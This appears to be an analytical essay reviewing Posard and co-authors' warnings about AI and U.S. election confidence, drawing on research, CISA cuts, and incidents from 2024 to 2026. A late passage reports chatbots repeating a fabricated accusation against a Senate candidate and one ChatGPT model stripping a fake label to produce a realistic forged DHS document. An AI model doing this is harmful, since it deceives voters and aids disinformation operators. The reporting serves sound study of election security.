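The results are modest but encouraging, because the people who reacted most strongly to the propaganda also responded most to the source label. However, the researchers measured feelings and self-reported likes, not confidence in elections. They also acknowledged that it was hard to judge how feasible it would be to reveal sources outside an experiment, since someone has to identify the source first. If Posard and his co-authors are right that AI helps operators hide their origins, such labels will be available less often.

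A general warning avoids this difficulty. Posard, Reininger and Helmus (2021), in *Countering Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections*, used focus groups and interviews to see how people responded to Russian memes and to a public service announcement from the FBI and CISA. Most participants thought the memes were American. Most also liked the announcement, which seemed especially relevant to them after interviewers revealed that the memes were Russian. This is a reason to broadcast such warnings, although people can like a warning and still be just as easy to fool.

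"Prebunking" is a more specific measure that prepares people for a false story before they meet it. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, use AI to produce prebunking messages from a fixed template, much as vaccine makers can adapt an mRNA platform to a new disease. They call the messages effective. The messages are meant to protect confidence against false stories about elections, which is closer to Posard's concern than likes on Facebook. Posard and his co-authors treat AI almost entirely as a tool for attackers and miss this use.

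### AI labels and trust in true content

A source label shows readers who is behind a message, whereas an AI label shows how it was made. AI labels risk further reducing trust among the audience Posard worries about, which already trusts too little.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested AI labels in a survey experiment on a large, representative sample of British adults. The labels made people rate content as less accurate but otherwise had limited effects. The researchers had worried that readers might trust unlabelled falsehoods more because they would assume a person wrote them. They cite studies in which labelling one text as misinformation lowered trust in unrelated information.

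The loss of trust extends to true content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarises work by Altay and Gilardi, who found that AI labels reduced trust in headlines even when the headlines were true, because participants assumed that AI had written the whole text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. It also cites evidence that readers trust AI-written text less in places where they believe some of the content is AI-generated and some is not, such as social media.

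In Posard's scenarios, AI labels would often be applied to the wrong material. If a county clerk used AI to draft an accurate notice about provisional ballots, the notice would be labelled and readers would trust it somewhat less, while the forged emails and paper flyers would go unlabelled. Only the fake conference call would be a good target for a label, and its makers would be unlikely to add one. The evidence therefore favours specific warnings about false stories over general reminders that AI is everywhere.

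### The agencies behind the plan

All three recommendations assume that the federal government is willing and able to carry them out, as it largely was in 2024. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that CISA set up a war room in 2024 to share intelligence with state and local officials, updated reporters every few hours, and taught the public about foreign disinformation. Just before the November 2026 midterms, the newspaper expected the agency to be largely absent on election day.

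The Trump administration dismantled much of CISA's election work in 2025. According to ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026), an Associated Press report, the administration cut about 1,000 of the agency's employees and $10 million from two cybersecurity programmes. One programme served state and local election officials and appears to be the information-sharing centre that Posard and his co-authors recommended by name. Attorney General Pam Bondi also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and that August Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

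The cuts affected each part of the plan. Several secretaries of state, who run elections in most states, told the Associated Press that CISA no longer offered live tabletop exercises, the kind of rehearsal Posard and his co-authors had proposed. They also could not get its penetration tests, in which friendly hackers look for weaknesses. Shenna Bellows of Maine wanted the government to restore intelligence briefings about foreign adversaries. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private testing.

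CISA did publish an election security plan on 24 September 2026, 40 days before the vote. Coker (2026), in *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms*, reports that the plan offered guidance and resources for protecting voter registration databases and voting machines. But the plan named no specific threat from Russia, Iran or China that year. The officials ABC News quotes as critics of the agency are all Democrats. Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, said some help had continued throughout, including free security reviews of public websites. But he too acknowledged that CISA had cut back, and he had hired one of its departing election advisers.

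The safeguards against partisanship now look harder to meet than the authors probably expected. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, announced the forthcoming plan while threatening election officials who did not cooperate with the administration's search for noncitizen voters. According to *Officials fear cybersecurity agency meant to protect US elections compromised by Trump* (2026), a ProPublica investigation republished by Raw Story, political appointees asked CISA in 2025 to secretly acquire a voting machine and hack it. Security researchers test voting machines for good reasons, but a secret test requested by political appointees is very different from the transparent, nonpartisan exercises in Posard's paper.

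Politicians can use even warnings about foreign interference for partisan ends. News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they’re wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026) reported in October that leading Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees were preparing for Trump to allege foreign interference to discredit unfavourable results. They wanted senior intelligence officials to be reachable immediately if he did. Posard and his co-authors had hoped to limit such partisan use by involving state and local officials.

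That local half of the plan depends less on the federal government, but it still needs money and staff. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* that officials warned the federal cuts had weakened working relationships and left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources. If Posard is right, trouble in one of those jurisdictions could damage confidence across the country.

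## What happened in the elections of 2024 to 2026

Posard and colleagues forecast that, without significant regulation, the 2024 election would "almost certainly not be spared" AI-made falsehoods. They also invented scenarios, but warned that these were not "a prediction of what could happen in 2024". In their conclusion they took a position between the forecast and the scenarios, anticipating more isolated threats to election assets and also "the conditions for a perfect storm".

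One convincing fake would have made the forecast true, so it is a weak test. More useful questions are how much AI was involved in the threats that did occur and whether the public lost confidence in the result.

Introducing the May 2024 interview with Posard, WhoWhatWhy's host called the storm "a very real possibility" that could bring down the integrity of the whole election. No transcript of the interview has turned up, nor has any statement by Posard after the vote, so his own view of how accurate the forecast was is unknown.

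### Four incidents from 2024

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters got phone calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The calls reached up to 20,000 people, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, admitted commissioning them and said he had wanted to show how dangerous AI was. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million and ruled that the existing law on robocalls covered AI voices. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the state's criminal charges in 2025. Biden, who wasn't on the ballot, won the primary easily on write-in votes.

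That summer, an Iranian hack produced something like the stolen emails in the first scenario. Hackers working for Iran's Revolutionary Guards tricked their way into email accounts connected to Donald Trump's campaign, took internal documents and offered them to journalists. Politico, the New York Times and the Washington Post received material and reported on the hack without publishing the documents. American agencies publicly blamed Iran in August, and prosecutors charged three men in September. An independent journalist later published the campaign's research file on J.D. Vance, Trump's running mate. Officials did not say that AI had played any part in the theft, and this kind of trickery is much older than ChatGPT. The bigger difference from the scenario was that the newspapers' editors withheld real documents, whereas Posard and his co-authors had imagined editors publishing forged emails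 after the FBI had called them fake.

On 24 October a video on X appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, opening postal ballots and tearing up the ones for Trump. It drew hundreds of thousands of views. The scenario includes almost the same video, set in neighbouring Philadelphia. The county's board of elections said that day that the materials were not genuine, and the next day the FBI and two other federal agencies said that Russians had made the video. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. No one has shown that making it took more than an actor, a camera and some printed paper.

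On election day, polling places in several swing states received bomb threats by email. Many came from Russian email domains, according to the FBI, and none was credible. Officials in Fulton County, Georgia, briefly cleared some polling places and kept them open later to make up the time. A bomb threat is only a few sentences long, so people can easily write one without a language model.

Only the robocall depended on AI, and an American commissioned it. The incidents also did not reinforce one another, as they would in a perfect storm. Nobody had deleted Pennsylvania's voter records, so there was no real disruption to make the Bucks County video believable, and local officials who knew what their envelopes looked like could deal with it in hours. Posard and his co-authors had wanted local officials to respond this way, with support from the federal government.

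### The case that people overestimated AI

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that generative AI has influenced elections less than almost everyone predicted. They were already sceptical before the 2024 votes. In all the counts they cite, which come from several countries, AI accounted for less than 10% of election falsehoods or of viral messages generally.

| Where | What researchers counted | AI's share |
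|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked | About 6% |
| Several countries | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| Worldwide | Misinformation fact-checked on Meta's platforms during elections | Under 1% |

Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of things that never happened) in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined.

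These shares are probably too low, because fact-checkers can only count what somebody recognises as AI. AI text is harder to recognise than a clumsy fake video, and people in the experiment by Spitale and colleagues usually failed to spot GPT-3's tweets. If a troll had ChatGPT write a post saying that postal ballots are unsafe, fact-checkers would most likely count it as an ordinary false post. But even if the true American share were three times the reported figure, AI would account for less than a fifth of the total.

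Simon and Altay attribute the low numbers partly to voters' limited attention. A falsehood has no effect unless someone sees it, and voters in a campaign already face more messages than they can take in. They also think the public debate has focused too much on the supply of misinformation and too little on the demand for it. People who look for false stories find plenty without AI, and a real photograph with a false caption is enough for them if it supports what they already believe. Better picture quality adds little. They point out that a poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a sharp one from a stranger, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it.

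They also cite an experiment that bears on Posard's concern about confidence in elections. Researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election, and found no effect on how legitimate they thought the election was or on whether they voted. Ordinary adverts are a poor proxy for a video of torn ballots, so the result shows only that six weeks of normal online campaigning does little to raise or lower confidence.

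One of their arguments doesn't work. They say that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it would probably have left traces such as discrepancies in the polls. But a voter who changes her mind because of a fake will tell the pollster her new choice, so the polls will move with the votes. Their more careful conclusion is that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones, and that researchers need much better data.

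They are closer to Posard than their title suggests. They think AI has distracted people from other dangers, including the intimidation of election officials, whom his paper calls "human assets". They also quote a CISA forecast that generative AI would probably bring no new risks in 2024 but might amplify existing ones. Posard and his co-authors had argued nearly the same thing, though they also wrote of a storm.

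### Trust, attention and cost

The main reply to Simon and Altay is that votes are the wrong thing to measure, because AI can do harm without changing how anyone votes. Some of that harm wouldn't appear in a count of fakes either.

In August 2024 Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a photograph of the crowd meeting her plane. The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that thousands of people had seen the crowd and journalists had taken their own pictures. The supposed proof was that the side of the plane showed no reflection of the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss real evidence as fake, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". Someone could dismiss genuine footage of an orderly ballot count in the same way. But the episode doesn't show how many people believed Trump, and warnings about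 AI may have helped him as much as AI did. Simon and Altay argue that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy.

The best evidence on attention comes from a new study by Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren, which they discussed with Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. The study followed 11 stories that Storm-1516 had invented about Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy between 2023 and 2025. One claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery in New York. Almost nobody had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before that story came out, and it is hard to tell the story without the word "Cartier". The researchers could therefore count all the posts on X that named Zelenskyy and see how the share containing "Cartier" changed when the story appeared.

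On average, the invented story made up about 8 per cent of all talk about Zelenskyy on X in the following week. The researchers also tracked Google searches for the stories. Linvill argues that this can matter even if nobody changes their mind, because policymakers may mistake what people are talking about for what people believe.

Eight per cent is a large share of posts, but it includes posts by people who mocked the Cartier story as well as those who believed it, and by the influencers whom the Russians used to launch it. Linvill also describes the stories as very well documented, so the selection probably favours ones that caught on. The figure reflects the whole process that he and Warren call narrative laundering, in which operators make up a story and post it, influencers pass it to communities that want it to be true, and ordinary users eventually repeat it without knowing where it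 came from. AI can make the first step cheaper, but the study doesn't show how much of the 8 per cent depended on that, and a good deal of it must have come from the influencers.

The evidence on cost is more direct. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, which covers a study of nearly 23,000 articles, the Russian-backed news site that adopted AI, DCWeekly, doubled its output. An operator benefits from that even if no votes change, although readers may ignore twice as many articles. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, says AI is also making foreign influence tactics harder to detect. If so, it raises the cost of defending against them, at a time when the American intelligence agencies have far fewer people doing that work.

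### Confidence after the vote

Posard's argument is about whether people accept the result, and in 2024 they mostly did. That had looked unlikely before the election. In September 2024, Gallup found that 28 per cent of Republicans were confident in the count, down from 40 per cent in 2022, compared with 84 per cent of Democrats. After Trump won, in a Pew Research Center survey that November, 88 per cent of voters thought the election had been run well, up from 59 per cent after the 2020 election.

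Nearly all of the improvement came from Trump's voters, among whom the figure rose from 21 per cent in 2020 to 93 per cent in 2024. It fell from 94 to 84 per cent among those who voted for the Democrat, so many Americans evidently judge an election by who won.

Only 21 per cent of the losing candidate's voters thought the 2020 election had been run well, compared with 84 per cent in 2024. Trump spent the weeks after his 2020 defeat alleging fraud, while Harris conceded the day after the 2024 vote. AI tools were far better and more widely available in 2024, so the rise in confidence is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is a main cause of distrust. It fits the older part of Posard's argument, in which politicians make the accusations and their supporters believe them.

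The 2024 election was not a fair test of the perfect storm, however, because it doesn't show how AI-made evidence would affect a losing side whose leader was telling it that the election had been stolen. The Bucks County video was aimed at Trump's supporters, who no longer needed a story about fraud once he won. Had he narrowly lost Pennsylvania, millions of people would have looked for evidence like that, and the county's denial might have counted for much less.

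The accusations have continued even though Trump won in 2024. In August 2026, Larry Norden, who runs the Brennan Center's elections work, told Hendrix in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) that the Trump administration was itself spreading a lot of false information about American elections.

### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual abuse. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people watched it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, which had made a similar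 false accusation against Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, in 2024.

The next morning NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had made such an accusation against Talarico. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot chatbots both repeated the accusation. The AI summary above Google's search results also repeated it, and cited pages that didn't mention it. Posard and his co-authors had treated AI as a way to create falsehoods, but in this case AI also spread them.

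Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article and used to direct the federal Foreign Malign Influence Center, thinks that chatbots make such a story seem more authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and that they take it to a much broader audience than a social media post could. Her point about authority is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish the broader audience, because NewsGuard tested what the chatbots produced when asked, and the number of Texans who asked is unknown. It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to reach the chatbots. Posard was writing about a different kind of damage, in which people come to doubt that officials will count the votes correctly. The video attacked a candidate and gave nobody a reason for that doubt.

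Other tests from 2026 seem at first to contradict one another. Norden and his colleagues posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and questioned all the major chatbots. Every chatbot disputed every theory, even under repeated pressure, although half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Huo reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026) that, in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods and avoided spreading them better than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse. But in a test by the Global Disinformation Index, reported in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of their answers.

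The difference probably comes from the questions. GDI was looking for "data voids", topics on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing, so that a chatbot searching the web finds mainly propaganda. Norden's team asked about theories that journalists and courts had been debunking for years. The Talarico story was a day old, and reliable outlets had published little or nothing about it.

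This is mildly good news for confidence in elections, because stories about rigged elections are rarely new. Norden expected those told in 2026 to repeat the ones from 2018 and 2020, such as claims that election workers had stuffed ballot boxes or that ballots had turned up after the polls closed. A chatbot can answer the latest version using what people have written about earlier ones, but it has no comparable material when someone invents an accusation against a candidate.

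Norden's team showed the chatbots AI-generated images that supported the conspiracy theories. The chatbots were uniformly bad at recognising that the images were AI-generated, even images they had made. Such material was not hard to get. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote 100 prompts for fake evidence of election fraud when most of the others refused. One ChatGPT model would not forge a federal document about a cover-up in 2024, but offered a joke version from a "Department of Hypothetical Security". A faster ChatGPT model then removed the label marking it as a fake and replaced the invented name with that of the Department of Homeland Security.

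That autumn, on 8 October, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russians ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranians invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

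The comments most closely resemble the flood of cheaply produced posts that Posard and his co-authors had feared, and they failed. The forged documents and the articles did better, but they also had the support of a research centre and seven supposed journalists, so AI alone can't explain how well they did. OpenAI can see only how people use its own products, so its account would not include an operator who runs a freely available model on a private computer.
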